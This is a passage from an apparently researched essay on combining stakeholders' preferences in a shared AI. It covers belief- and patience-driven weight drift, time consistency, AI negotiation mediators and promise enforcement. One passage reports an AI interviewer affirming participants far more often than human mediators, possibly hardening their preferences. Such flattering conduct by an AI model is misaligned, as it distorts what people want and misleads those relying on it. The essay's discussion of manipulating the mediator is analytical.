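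In the first run, the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards the sceptic's goal, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned towards the optimist's. The sceptic gave eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, while the optimist gave them 100%, so the optimist's relative weight had risen about sixfold. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. The optimist's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for the sceptic's goal.

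Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward the losing side would expect under its own beliefs, by running 100 simulations from each position. The sceptic's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned and then dropped sharply, while the optimist's collapsed at the first slip.

The optimist could never recover, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A stakeholder that rounds 99.9% up to 100% when reporting its beliefs to the AI could lose all its influence in the same way. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* tested the agent only on crossing one small grid, and its conference referees asked for more varied experiments. The simulation illustrates the theorem, but its outcome affected no real people.

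### Are both sides really better off?

The amounts Alice and Bob each expect from their bet add up to 54, but no division of the cake gives them a total of more than 40. At least one of them is badly wrong, and once the robot sees the colour, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing.

*No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) argues that such agreements deserve less respect than ordinary trades. People can trade because their tastes differ without either being mistaken, but if they trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. The paper therefore counts a change as an improvement only if everyone wants it and there is some belief that, if everyone held it, would justify each person's preference.

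The cake bet fails this test. If both thought the chance of red was p, Alice would expect 30p and Bob 30(1 − p). Alice would prefer the bet to an even split only if p were above two thirds, and Bob only if p were below one third. The swap between A and B passes because it depends on how much they care about each decision, not on a disagreement about the facts.

The 2025 paper *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* studies how to combine the preferences of people who are unsure of the probabilities. It traces earlier impossibility theorems to spurious unanimity, in which people with different tastes and different beliefs agree on a choice because the two disagreements cancel out. It also proves that a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting people's tastes even when everyone accepts the same range of possible probabilities, so correcting the stakeholders'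 beliefs may not remove every difficulty.

An AI may also have better information than the people it serves. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, objects that Desai and colleagues' policy then serves the group worse than it could, and suggests trying to reconcile the parties' probabilities. If the robot had good evidence that the cake was red, it could tell Bob before he agreed to the bet.

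Critch would reply that the parties prefer the bet, and that a shared system they find unattractive may lose out to separate, competing ones. His theorem also assumes that each party already knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Critch and Russell call this a persistent disagreement, meaning one that the agent cannot mediate. An AI should therefore help the parties share their evidence before it lets them bet on their remaining disagreements.

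Even then, they might choose to limit their losses. One referee thought that people often prefer a fair policy to a Pareto optimal one that favours the other side. If Alice and Bob agreed that neither's share of the weight could fall below 40%, the robot would always split the cake. Each would expect to get 7 less, but neither could end up with nothing.

### How patience shifts the weights

Differences in patience also move the weights, even if everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose the AI maximises the sum, over all periods t, of

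w₁d₁ᵗu₁(t) + w₂d₂ᵗu₂(t),

where dᵢ is party i's discount factor and uᵢ(t) is its utility in period t. In period t, the first party's weight relative to the second's is

(w₁ / w₂) × (d₁ / d₂)ᵗ.

With equal starting weights and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the more patient party gains about 5.6% in relative weight each period.

| Periods elapsed | Patient party's weight relative to the other's | Patient party's share of the total |
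|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 2.9 | 75% |
| 50 | 14.9 | 94% |
| 100 | 223 | 99.6% |

The impatient party would have reason to ask for more influence at the start in return. If it began with three quarters of the weight, the two parties would have equal weight after about 20 periods. This is a gradual version of the trade that the laboratory pairs found, with the impatient player going first.

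People can also disagree about what counts as an equal start. A steady stream of 1 per period is worth 20 in total to someone with a discount factor of 0.95, and 10 to someone with 0.90. If the AI adjusts the utilities so that each party values such a stream equally, the impatient party starts with twice the weight, and the patient party's weight catches up after about 13 periods.

Both parties can calculate this drift on the first day, whereas a shift due to beliefs surprises the party that loses weight. If the parties differ in both patience and beliefs, the effects multiply, and party i's weight in period t becomes wᵢ × dᵢᵗ × Pᵢ(o). Accurate predictions could therefore offset an impatient party's decline for a while.

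### Keeping to the plan

An AI could avoid the drift by restoring the original weights every period, but it would then keep abandoning its own plans. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, who have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and choose the option with the highest total discounted utility. If they can have 10 each today or 15 each tomorrow, they take the 10, because 10 + 10 = 20 and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both dates are one day later, they prefer to wait for the 15, because 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35. An AI that reset their weights to equal each day would therefore plan to wait, then take the 10 when the first date arrived.

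Jackson and Yariv proved that any way of combining such preferences is time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and does not follow one person's preferences alone. They also asked laboratory participants to choose payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants showed a bias towards the present like the couple's, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

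Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replied that the theorem assumes that the group ranks future options the same way whatever the date. Without that assumption, a group can be consistent. If the AI multiplies each partner's weight by that partner's discount factor after the first day, the weights become 0.5 and 0.8. Taking 10 immediately then scores 13 and waiting for 15 scores 13.35, the same as the day before, so the AI keeps to its plan. Millner and Heal proved that, for weighted sums of this kind, the weights must change in this way for the AI to be consistent. They also pointed out that the laboratory participants made one-off choices, so the experiment could not show whether participants would have abandoned a plan.

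Drifting weights conflict with the usual form of reinforcement learning, which trains an AI to maximise a numerical reward. The reward is usually Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action, not on earlier ones. Pitis proved that such a reward cannot in general represent several parties with different discount factors if the AI is to have consistent preferences, keep to its plans and be indifferent between two options whenever all the parties are.

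Pitis uses the example of an agent that must choose between work and play each day to illustrate the problem. We can treat work and play as the wishes of two stakeholders. One values play at 0.5 a day and has a discount factor of 0.5, while the other values work at 0.3 a day and has a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Total value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
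| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But if the AI returns to equal weights the next day, the same plan is best again, so it plays every day, which is the worst of the four. If it instead reduces the weights to 0.5 and 0.9 after the first day, working from then on scores 2.70 and playing once more scores 2.68, so it works.

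The AI can do this without storing its whole history. Pitis shows that one extra number per party is enough. Each period, the AI multiplies that number by the party's discount factor and divides it by a common discount factor.

### How long should the first agreement last?

A perfectly consistent AI keeps following the preferences its stakeholders had on the first day. Whether this is fair depends partly on whether its stakeholders are still the same people.

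Millner and Heal imagine 60-year-old twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who each inherit half of a fortune. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers. A planner who restored equal weights would give Ada some of Bertha's savings. They argue that most people would think this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

The comparison with a shared AI is imperfect because Ada had money and spent it, while an impatient stakeholder's weight in the formula falls over time whether or not the stakeholder has received anything. If no decision it cared about came up in the first 20 periods, the stakeholder would lose influence without having benefited from its early weight. The stakeholders could address this by agreeing in advance which early decisions the impatient one would control.

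Ada also made her own choices, whereas future members of a group have not agreed to anything. Millner and Heal's second example is a country that discovers oil and decides in each generation how much to extract. They predict that each generation will apply its own weights afresh, but they don't present this as a moral ideal. An AI shared by institutions whose leaders change every few years falls somewhere between these two cases.

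Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting. In each period, the AI calculates

new weight = η × (old weight after the drift) + (1 − η) × (standard weight),

where η is a number between 0 and 1. At η = 1, the first agreement lasts for ever, and at η = 0, the AI starts afresh every period. Take the parties with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, set both standard weights at 1 and use 0.95 as the common factor. At η = 0.98, the impatient party's weight falls towards 0.28 instead of zero, and at η = 0.9 it falls only to about 0.68. The patient party's weight stays at 1. These figures depend on the choice of common factor, which Pitis regards as an unresolved ethical question.

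Giving later preferences some influence may leave the first planners only slightly worse off. In a version of the work-and-play example, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. The first day's planners could get at most 3.200. At η = 0.98 they got 3.198, and the agent still eventually played every tenth day. They got 2.635 when the agent started afresh each day.

### Serving different stakeholders at different times

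The methods described so far start from what the stakeholders would accept in advance. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, instead ask whether the AI has served each of them as events unfold. They call this aim temporal pluralism. A series of decisions can reflect different stakeholders' values at different times, even if no single decision suits everyone.

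Designers who adopt this approach have to choose a measure of how well each stakeholder has done so far, the times at which to check it, and a formula that combines the results into one score. In Klassen and colleagues' example, an AI books restaurants for five friends. It counts how often each friend has eaten at their preferred type of restaurant and, after every ten dinners, multiplies the counts together. This formula, known as Nash welfare, gives a score of zero if any friend's count is zero.

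Suppose there are only two friends and 20 dinners, and the AI checks after the 10th and 20th. If the friends alternate choosing restaurants, each has had 5 good dinners at the first check and 10 at the second, for a score of 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500. If one friend chooses the first ten restaurants and the other the last ten, the score is 10 × 0 × 10 × 10 = 0. If the AI checked only at the end, both plans would score 100. If it checked after every dinner, every plan would score zero, because one friend would not have had a good dinner by the first check. Klassen and colleagues warn that constant checking may make a high score impossible.

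Early checks can also prevent trades that everybody wants. If A gets today's decision and B gets next year's, any check before B's turn scores the swap at zero under the same formula, because B has won nothing yet. The AI might then refuse the swap, although both would benefit. The measure of satisfaction could account for intensity or discounting, but the designers would still have to decide how long a stakeholder may reasonably wait.

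Both approaches require the AI to remember the past. Under Critch's rule, Alice's weight rises each time she predicts well, however much cake she has already had. Under temporal pluralism, as in perpetual voting, a party's recent wins are usually a reason to serve somebody else next. Temporal pluralism therefore better protects against one party ending up with almost nothing, but it can lose some of the gains from trade. Klassen and colleagues do not claim to know which scoring scheme suits people best, and they suggest studying how people already take turns and queue.

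### Misreporting beliefs and patience

The cake example shows that Critch's rule does not always discourage lying. A conference referee suggested that it would, because a party gains weight by predicting accurately.

Suppose Alice still thinks red is 90% likely but tells the robot she has no idea, so it records 50%. Bob honestly reports 10%. If the cake is red, Alice's weight is five times Bob's and she gets all of it. If it is green, Bob's weight is only 1.8 times hers, not enough for him to get the whole cake, so the robot splits it. By her true beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, instead of 27. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than the 20 he would get from always splitting the cake.

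Alice has to know roughly what Bob will report, but Critch's model assumes that she does. Freeman, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan (2017), in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, found a related limit for bets with money. No betting mechanism can reward honest reports, leave nobody expecting to lose, run without a subsidy and also make every mutually attractive bet. Their auction has the first three properties and came close to the fourth in simulations with data from real contests. An AI that shares out influence may similarly have to leave some bets unmade to get honest answers.

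Stakeholders can also easily misreport their patience. If the starting weights are fixed and equal, a stakeholder with a discount factor of 0.90 can claim 0.95 to keep its influence from declining, and its starting weight stays the same. If the AI instead adjusts the weights so that a steady stream of benefits counts equally for everyone, the same claim halves the stakeholder's starting weight. This makes the lie less attractive, because an impatient stakeholder cares most about the early decisions.

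### What the theory leaves open

Critch listed honest reporting as one of six problems to solve before people could use his result to negotiate over a real system. He thought the easiest was ensuring that each party does at least as well as it would without an agreement. The weights also may not determine a single policy. Where the edge of the set of available outcomes is straight, many policies are tied, and the parties need another rule to choose a division.

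*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, a 2025 paper on AI that writes a group's statement one word or word fragment at a time, uses a small simulation to compare two possible rules. One maximises the sum of the members' utilities, and the other maximises Nash welfare, the product of those utilities, which Klassen and colleagues also use. As opinions became more polarised, a subgroup could gain more by breaking away from the policy that maximised the sum, but no subgroup could gain by breaking away from the Nash policy. The simulation had only three choices at each of four steps, so it is weak evidence of how either rule would work over years of real decisions.

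Critch also thought that the parties should be able to trade information. If Bob has seen the baker's order book, Alice might give up some weight in return for what he knows. The AI would have to learn what the parties want and believe, since few people could write down their utilities and probabilities in full. Critch thought the hardest problem was an AI that others can copy or simulate, because they might find ways to extort concessions from it.

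Critch and Russell add that stakeholders usually keep some control over a system after it starts running. The theorem treats the policy as fixed once they have agreed on it, so it does not cover cases where a losing party can still change the AI's instructions.

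## Can an AI mediator find trades that people miss?

Critch's theorem assumes the AI knows what each party wants. Real stakeholders often keep this to themselves, and many miss deals that both sides would have preferred. An AI that could find such deals would be useful even to people who would never let it decide for them.

### Why people overlook good trades

*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found in two studies that most negotiators began by assuming that the other side wanted the opposite of what they wanted. Those who discovered the other side's real interests early earned more than those who discovered them late, and many never noticed that both sides wanted the same thing on some issue.

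*Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017), a course reading, describes a simulation in which Thompson had pairs negotiate eight issues. Both negotiators wanted the same outcome on two of the issues, yet 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a review of 32 studies in which negotiators missed a shared preference in one out of five agreements.

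Trades are also hard to see if the parties settle one issue before they discuss the next. If A and B consider only today's decision, whatever one gains the other loses, and a coin toss looks like a fair compromise. They can see the swap only by comparing both decisions. With more issues, there are soon too many combinations to compare by hand. Five issues with five possible settlements each make 3,125 combinations.

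People also hide their priorities, often for good reason. Suppose A admits that it cares far more about today's decision than next year's. B could then demand next year's decision plus a 38% chance of winning today's. A would expect 0.62 × 9 = 5.58, barely more than the 5.5 from coin tosses, while B would expect 9.14 instead of the 8 it gets from the simple swap. Yang and Nyarko write that whoever reveals their priorities first bears all the risk, even though both sides share the gains from openness.

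### A dispute over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch tested whether a mediator could help in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. They recruited 164 people to play online sellers in a dispute with a buyer, who had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the wrong one had arrived. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. The two could negotiate over a refund, the reviews and apologies. Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues according to how much each mattered to them, and could earn a bonus for achieving the goals they rated highly.

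The language model GPT-4o always played the buyer and had 57 of its 100 points on the refund. In 55 disputes, a GPT-5 mediator could step in after any message. In another 50, a human could do so, and the remaining 59 had no mediator. The human mediators were online workers, not trained professionals. Both kinds of mediator could see the two sides' points, so they didn't have to work out what either side wanted.

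The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Its suggestions were also more specific. In one dispute it proposed either a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage, or a partial refund if the buyer kept the jersey and both sides updated their reviews. The human mediators' suggestions included general reminders that both sides would have to give something up.

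It is less clear that these suggestions led to better deals. Hale and Gratch measured the room for trade by comparing the two sides' priorities, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A seller with average priorities would score only about 0.1, because both sides cared most about the refund. As the score rose, disputants with the AI mediator gained more points in total relative to those with a human one. But the evidence was marginal (p = 0.056). A pattern at least this strong would appear in 5.6% of such experiments even if the two kinds of mediator were equally good. The comparison also left out disputes without a mediator, so it cannot show that the AI was better than no mediator.

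One side walked away in 47% of the disputes with the AI mediator, 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those with a human mediator. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance. But the AI calmed sellers, whose messages showed less negative emotion just after it spoke than just before.

Each pair had a single dispute with no later rounds. A seller could trade a refund for a better review immediately, without relying on the buyer to return a favour later.

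### Asking again after the deal

People may speak more freely once they have less to lose. Yang and Nyarko give the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web domain. The buyer will hide the deadline while negotiating the price, because a seller who knew about it could hold out for more, but can safely mention it once they have agreed on a price.

In a January 2026 test of this idea, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a domain. Some pairs kept the deal they reached. For 75 other pairs, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately after the deal and drafted a new one, which took effect only if both sides accepted it. The negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed this procedure in 1985 and called it a post-settlement settlement.

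Both sides accepted the AI's draft in 65 of the 75 pairs. Participants who had the mediator rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for those who did not. The AI kept the price unchanged in 73 pairs and added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original deals had included any such terms.

Many of these additions fill gaps in a contract, so they are weaker evidence that an AI can find trades in which each side gives something up. Yang and Nyarko also measured how satisfied people felt, not how much the deals were worth to them. The other pairs were not interviewed, so part of the difference may come from the attention the AI gave each side.

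Earlier software had much less success. In a 2016 study that Yang and Nyarko describe, 163 pairs reached deals that could have been better for both sides, but only 21 improved them. The program relied on priorities that people had entered before bargaining and could not revise. To use its suggestions, pairs also had to reopen talks, which participants in a similar study had found unpleasant.

Unlike the buyer and seller, A and B will bargain again next year. If B learns after this year's deal how much A cared about it, B can use that knowledge in next year's. Settling first therefore protects A for only one round, unless the mediator keeps A's answers secret.

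### What a trade over time would require

A mediator that arranged trades over time would have to learn how much each stakeholder cares about each decision and forecast which decisions will come up later. It would then search for packages the parties prefer, estimate how each package would affect people outside the deal, and explain its proposal well enough for the parties to judge it.

Hale and Gratch tested whether a mediator that already knew people's priorities could propose packages. Yang and Nyarko's mediator also had to find out what people wanted. Neither experiment required the mediator to forecast later decisions or estimate the effects on outsiders, although mistakes in either task could turn a good trade into a bad one.

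Suppose next year's decision will arise only with probability q. Ignoring discounting, B expects 8q from the swap and 1.5 + 4q from coin tosses, so it should accept the swap only if q is above 37.5%. If the mediator estimated q at 60% when it was really 30%, B would accept a swap worth 2.4 to it over coin tosses worth 2.7.

A mediator that interviewed only A and B would also miss the trade's effects on anyone else. Suppose a third stakeholder, C, wants the same result as B today and values it at 14. The swap takes away C's even chance of getting that result, an expected loss of 7. On a common scale, this is more than the combined gain to A and B, which is only 6 even if next year's decision is certain to arise.

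The closest test so far is *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), which has language-model agents negotiate repeatedly, each time over five issues with four options each. One agent proposes a complete deal, the others vote on it, and the first deal to pass is final. A deal can contain only options for the current issues, so any promise about the next negotiation must be made outside it. Each agent bargains for itself, so the study doesn't test a mediator.

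### Learning what people want

Human mediators can interview each side before a joint session, but in a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, 34% skipped substantive conversations beforehand in civil cases and 61% in family cases. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites these figures as a reason to use AI, which could interview everyone at once and at little cost.

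In one study, 38 students were asked to prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. An AI system built on GPT-4o interviewed 20 of them, and professional mediators interviewed the other 18. Each interview lasted about ten minutes. The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95.

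The AI also affirmed what the students said in 37% of its messages, almost twice as often as the professionals did. After the interviews, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as more important by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a professional rated them as less important by 0.36 points. The groups were small and the affirmation may not be the cause, but the results suggest that a mediator could strengthen the preferences it is trying to measure and make a trade harder to reach. Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions so that the AI challenged vague answers, and with another 22 students it affirmed only 17% of the time. None of the students went on to negotiate, so nobody knows whether the interviews would lead to better agreements.

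Preferences can also change during a negotiation. When Hale and Gratch asked sellers for their priorities again after the dispute, the correlation with their first answers averaged only 0.58, where 1 would mean that the order had stayed the same. If priorities can shift this much in one short dispute, an estimate of how much B will care about next year's decision may be badly out of date by then. The mediator could ask again before carrying out the second half of a trade. But if new answers could alter the terms, A might exaggerate how much it cares about the decision it had promised to B.

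Some stakeholders will deliberately mislead the mediator. Yang and Nyarko cite theoretical work showing that adding a mediator does not by itself give rational parties a reason to reveal what they know. Asking each party to divide 100 points, as the sellers did, helps a little because a party can then exaggerate one priority only by understating another, as with storable votes. But it can still lie about which issue matters most, perhaps to get something in return for a concession it would have made anyway.

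### Can language models find the best package?

If the mediator knows everyone's priorities and no decision affects the value of another, it can find trades by considering each decision separately and favouring whichever side has more at stake, as the AI with equal weights did for A and B. A simple program could do this without a language model.

The search becomes difficult when the value of one decision depends on another, as with the servers that are useless without someone to run them. The mediator then has to compare whole packages of decisions, and 20 yes-or-no decisions produce more than a million possible packages. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes in complex, interdependent issue negotiations* (2025) represents preferences as a network that links the issues whose values depend on each other. A program can search this network, but someone still has to learn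 from the stakeholders which issues to link.

Researchers have mostly tested language models as negotiators that cannot see the other side's priorities. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations over five issues, including one on which both sides wanted the same result. The models reached a deal 96% of the time, but only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto optimal. On average, the deals lost about a fifth of the available joint value, and 77% of them did not include the result both sides wanted on the shared issue. A package drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on that issue.

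These models made much the same mistake as Thompson's negotiators, partly because they projected their own priorities onto the other side. Li and colleagues had a model read the same transcript several times, but changed the model's own priorities between readings. It identified a negotiator's top priority 67% of the time when its own priorities matched that negotiator's, and 52% when they were in the opposite order. A mediator with no stake in the outcome should be less prone to this kind of projection.

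Other tests have had better results. In *PieArena* (2026), Zhu, Cui and colleagues gave business students and language models the same job offer to negotiate. Pairs of students captured 87% of the largest possible joint gain. Two copies of GPT-5 captured 96%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 captured 80%. Claude's figure rose to 90% when the researchers added software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. With this software, none of the models did significantly worse than the students.

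Results also vary widely between studies. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that even the best model came close to a Pareto optimal deal in only 21% of its tasks. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, the leading models lost only 1.1 percentage points of the available value. The studies used different tasks, which may partly explain why some found much larger losses than others.

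Parties may be unable to notice such losses. Li and colleagues point out that their transcripts read like polite, successful negotiations. The researchers found the missing value only when they compared each deal with every possible alternative. A mediator that knew both sides' priorities could make this comparison and include it in its explanation. It could tell A and B that they had settled for 5.5 each when another package would give them 9 and 8. The parties could then check the numbers against what they really wanted.

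### Writing a compromise instead of a trade

Some AI systems look for a position that everyone can accept. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) explains how it worked in an online citizens' assembly, where groups of four or five people discussed one question at a time. The AI drafted four statements from their written opinions, and the participants ranked the drafts and criticised the winner. The AI then wrote four revisions, and the participants chose between the best revision and the original winner.

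According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, who preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided afterwards. The first drafts reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them, but the revisions gave minority opinions more than proportional weight.

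Finding common ground differs from arranging a trade. Suppose A and B compromised halfway on both decisions, and half a victory were worth half as much as a whole one. A would get 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 and B would get 1.5 + 4 = 5.5, the same as they could expect from tossing a coin for each decision. The swap gives A 9 and B 8 because each wins outright on the decision they care about more. A system that seeks the most acceptable answer to each question separately would never propose that swap.

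In Briman, Shapiro and Talmon's *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, members similarly cannot say that one clause is vital and another trivial. The model treats each possible document as a point in space and assumes that members judge it only by how close it is to their ideal. The mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a point between them, nearer to the larger one. If three members want to spend 20 on a project and one wants to spend 60, it proposes 30. Members vote on whether to join the new coalition, and the process repeats until one coalition has a majority. The mediator considers one merger at a time without planning ahead, and the model assumes that the mediator has everyone's ideal document.

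Some critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, did not think deliberation should aim for consensus. A trade avoids part of this objection because A and B can keep disagreeing about both decisions. But it also gives them less reason to examine each other's arguments, and if one of them is wrong about the facts, a discussion might have been more useful to them than the trade.

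### Should one system know everybody's priorities?

A mediator that could calculate a good trade for A and B could also calculate the worst deal that each would accept. If it leaked A's numbers to B, B could demand the deal that leaves A with 5.58. The mediator's operator could do the same, or steer the parties towards packages that suited the operator.

One proposed safeguard is to make the mediator an information fiduciary, with a duty not to use what people tell it against them. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company cannot be loyal to its users if it also owes loyalty to its shareholders, and that the label might mainly delay stronger regulation. Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that the law already deals with people who owe duties to several parties, and that the objection confuses a firm's duties with those of its managers. Yang and Nyarko, who summarise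 this debate, think the objection is weaker when a mediator serves two people in a single transaction and makes no money from their information. A mediator that served the same stakeholders for years would be harder to defend on these grounds, because it would know more about them and the information would stay useful.

The design can reduce the danger. Bergen and Kraus have their AI interview each party without knowing anything about the others, so it cannot reveal their secrets in conversation. But they acknowledge that such an interviewer cannot find trade-offs on its own, and something has to combine the answers. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, a second AI agent combined them. It saw both interviews but talked to neither party, and people could leave out anything they wanted to keep private.

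Even a mediator that keeps what each side tells it confidential will reveal something through its proposals. If it suggests that A make today's decision and B make next year's, B can guess which one matters more to A. Yang and Nyarko's rule limits the harm within one deal, because each side can only accept the proposal or keep what it already has. But B can still remember A's priorities when they next negotiate.

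The mediator could at least delete the interviews once a deal is complete. But for a trade over time, it would have to keep the agreed terms until next year so that A and B have a record of who owes what.

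## What keeps a promise of later influence from being broken?

A record of the trade shows what A owes B, but A could still refuse to deliver. By next year A will already have won the first decision, and keeping its promise will mean giving up another decision worth 2 to it. B therefore needs a commitment, an arrangement that makes a promise credible because the party who made it can't break it or would lose something by doing so.

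### How much risk can B accept?

Suppose there is a probability p that A breaks its promise and wins both decisions. Leaving discounting aside, B expects 8(1 − p) from the swap and 5.5 from coin tosses, so it should refuse if p is above 5/16, or about 31%. If B discounts the future, the limit falls to

p = 1/2 − 3/(16d),

which is 29% at a discount factor of 0.9 and only 12.5% at 0.5.

The limit also depends on what happens after a breach. If A votes its own way next year and a coin toss settles the tie, B still expects 4 from that decision. The swap is then worth 8 − 4p to B, which beats the coin tosses as long as p is below 5/8. The group can therefore double the risk that B can accept by having a coin toss settle the decision after a breach, instead of letting A decide.

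A gains only 2 by breaking the promise, although B loses 8. Any penalty that takes more than 2 from A, such as the loss of a deposit of computing time, would remove the temptation. In sensible swaps, each side usually has little to gain by breaking its promise, because it gives up what it cares about least. But a deposit that is large enough today may be too small if next year's decision matters much more to A than A expected.

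### When repeated dealing is enough

A and B may not need a deposit if they expect to keep trading. Suppose they face one decision a year and take turns being the one who cares more about it. Compared with a coin toss, a stakeholder loses c by giving way and gains b when the other gives way. If either breaks a promise, they settle every later decision by coin toss.

A stakeholder whose turn it is to give way pays c now, receives b next year, pays c the year after, and so on. Keeping its promises is worth

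−c + db − d²c + d³b − … = (db − c) / (1 − d²).

Breaking them is worth 0, because the stakeholder pays nothing now and gains nothing later. Promises therefore hold if db is at least c, or

d ≥ c/b.

If each decision is worth 8 to one side and 2 to the other, a side loses 1 by giving way and gains 4 when the favour is returned, so a discount factor of 0.25 is enough for it to keep its promise. This factor has to include the chance that the relationship continues. A stakeholder that values next year's benefits at 90% of today's, but sees only a one-in-four chance that its partner will still be there, has an effective discount factor of 0.225 and will break its promise.

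In *Barter Relationships*, Prendergast and Stole (2000) studied repeated barter to understand the Russian economy of the time. They reached a similar conclusion, that trust could make up for a lack of money only if people dealt with each other often.

Unusually important decisions put more strain on a promise. With the same numbers, the future of the relationship is worth

d(b − dc) / (1 − d²)

to a stakeholder about to give way. That is 14.7 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 2.3 at 0.5. The less patient stakeholder would keep every ordinary promise, which costs it 1, but break one that cost it 3. Years of kept promises on minor matters are therefore limited evidence about what a partner will do when much more is at stake.

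B's threat to stop trading for good is also rather hard to believe, since carrying it out would hurt B as well as A. If A expects B to forgive a broken promise and resume trading, the threat won't deter A. B could more credibly insist that A give way several times before they go back to taking turns, because B would benefit from that punishment.

All of this breaks down if A and B know which decision will be their last. Whoever is due to give way on it has no future favours to protect and will refuse. The other side can foresee that refusal, so it has no reason to give way on the decision before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier decision. A contract to share an AI system until a fixed date could create this problem. Storable votes avoid it because nobody has to repay anyone.

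Clifford Carrubba and Craig Volden modelled the same temptation in larger groups in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions* (2000). Members of a coalition pass one another's bills in turn, and a member whose own bill has passed would rather not support the rest. The coalition survives only if its members value future deals enough. Recruiting more members than the coalition needs can help. If a bill needs three votes out of five and the coalition has four members, one deserter cannot defeat the bill and so gains little. The drawback is that the members must also support a fourth member's bill.

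### What people do without enforcement

People trade votes more than this reasoning predicts, even when they know which vote will be the last. In *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) put people in committees of three to vote on three proposals in a known order. Each proposal gave one member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the others, so it needed a vote from someone who would lose points. Participants could not talk or make agreements, and the experimenters formed new groups at random for each of 12 rounds, so nobody could build a reputation.

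Purely selfish voters would reject all three proposals. A member who supports someone else's proposal loses 2 points but gains 6 if that person returns the favour, so support is worthwhile if the chance of that is above one third. A second study by Fischbacher and Schudy, *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, added groups in which one member, the chair, chose the order of the proposals. The table shows how often members voted for a proposal that reduced their own points.

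| Who set the order | Ballot | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, at random | Secret | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| Computer, at random | Open | 67% | 40% | 15% |
| Chair | Secret | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| Chair | Open | 75% | 51% | 28% |

Early proposals did best because the other members still hoped for something in return. Open ballots helped by showing who deserved a reward. But even with open ballots, when the order was random, the member who benefited from the first proposal repaid a supporter only 39% of the time if the supporter's own proposal came second, and 25% of the time if it came third. Fischbacher and Schudy calculate that supporting the first proposal still left both supporters slightly better off on average with open ballots, but slightly worse off with secret ones.

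Chairs put their own proposal first in 61% of cases and did so more often as the experiment went on. Members whose proposals came last sometimes punished them by voting no, but not often enough to make the chairs' tactic unprofitable. Yet in secret ballots, chairs returned favours more often than other members did.

People who expect to benefit first may also turn down a safer deal. In other sessions of the first study, the committee began by voting on a package of all three proposals, which would have given everyone 2 points. If any member vetoed the package, the committee voted on the proposals one at a time. The member whose proposal came first vetoed the package 47% of the time with open ballots, compared with 25% with secret ballots. By the last rounds of the open-ballot sessions, that rate had risen to about 70%.

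By vetoing, that member could expect about 1.5 points more than the package offered. A veto left the member whose proposal came second with 0.6 points less than the package, and the member whose proposal came third with 3.7 points less. A and B face the same choice between one binding instruction that settles both decisions and a promise about the second, and B should ask for A's reasons if A prefers the promise.

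### Negotiators who expect to leave, and those who expect to stay

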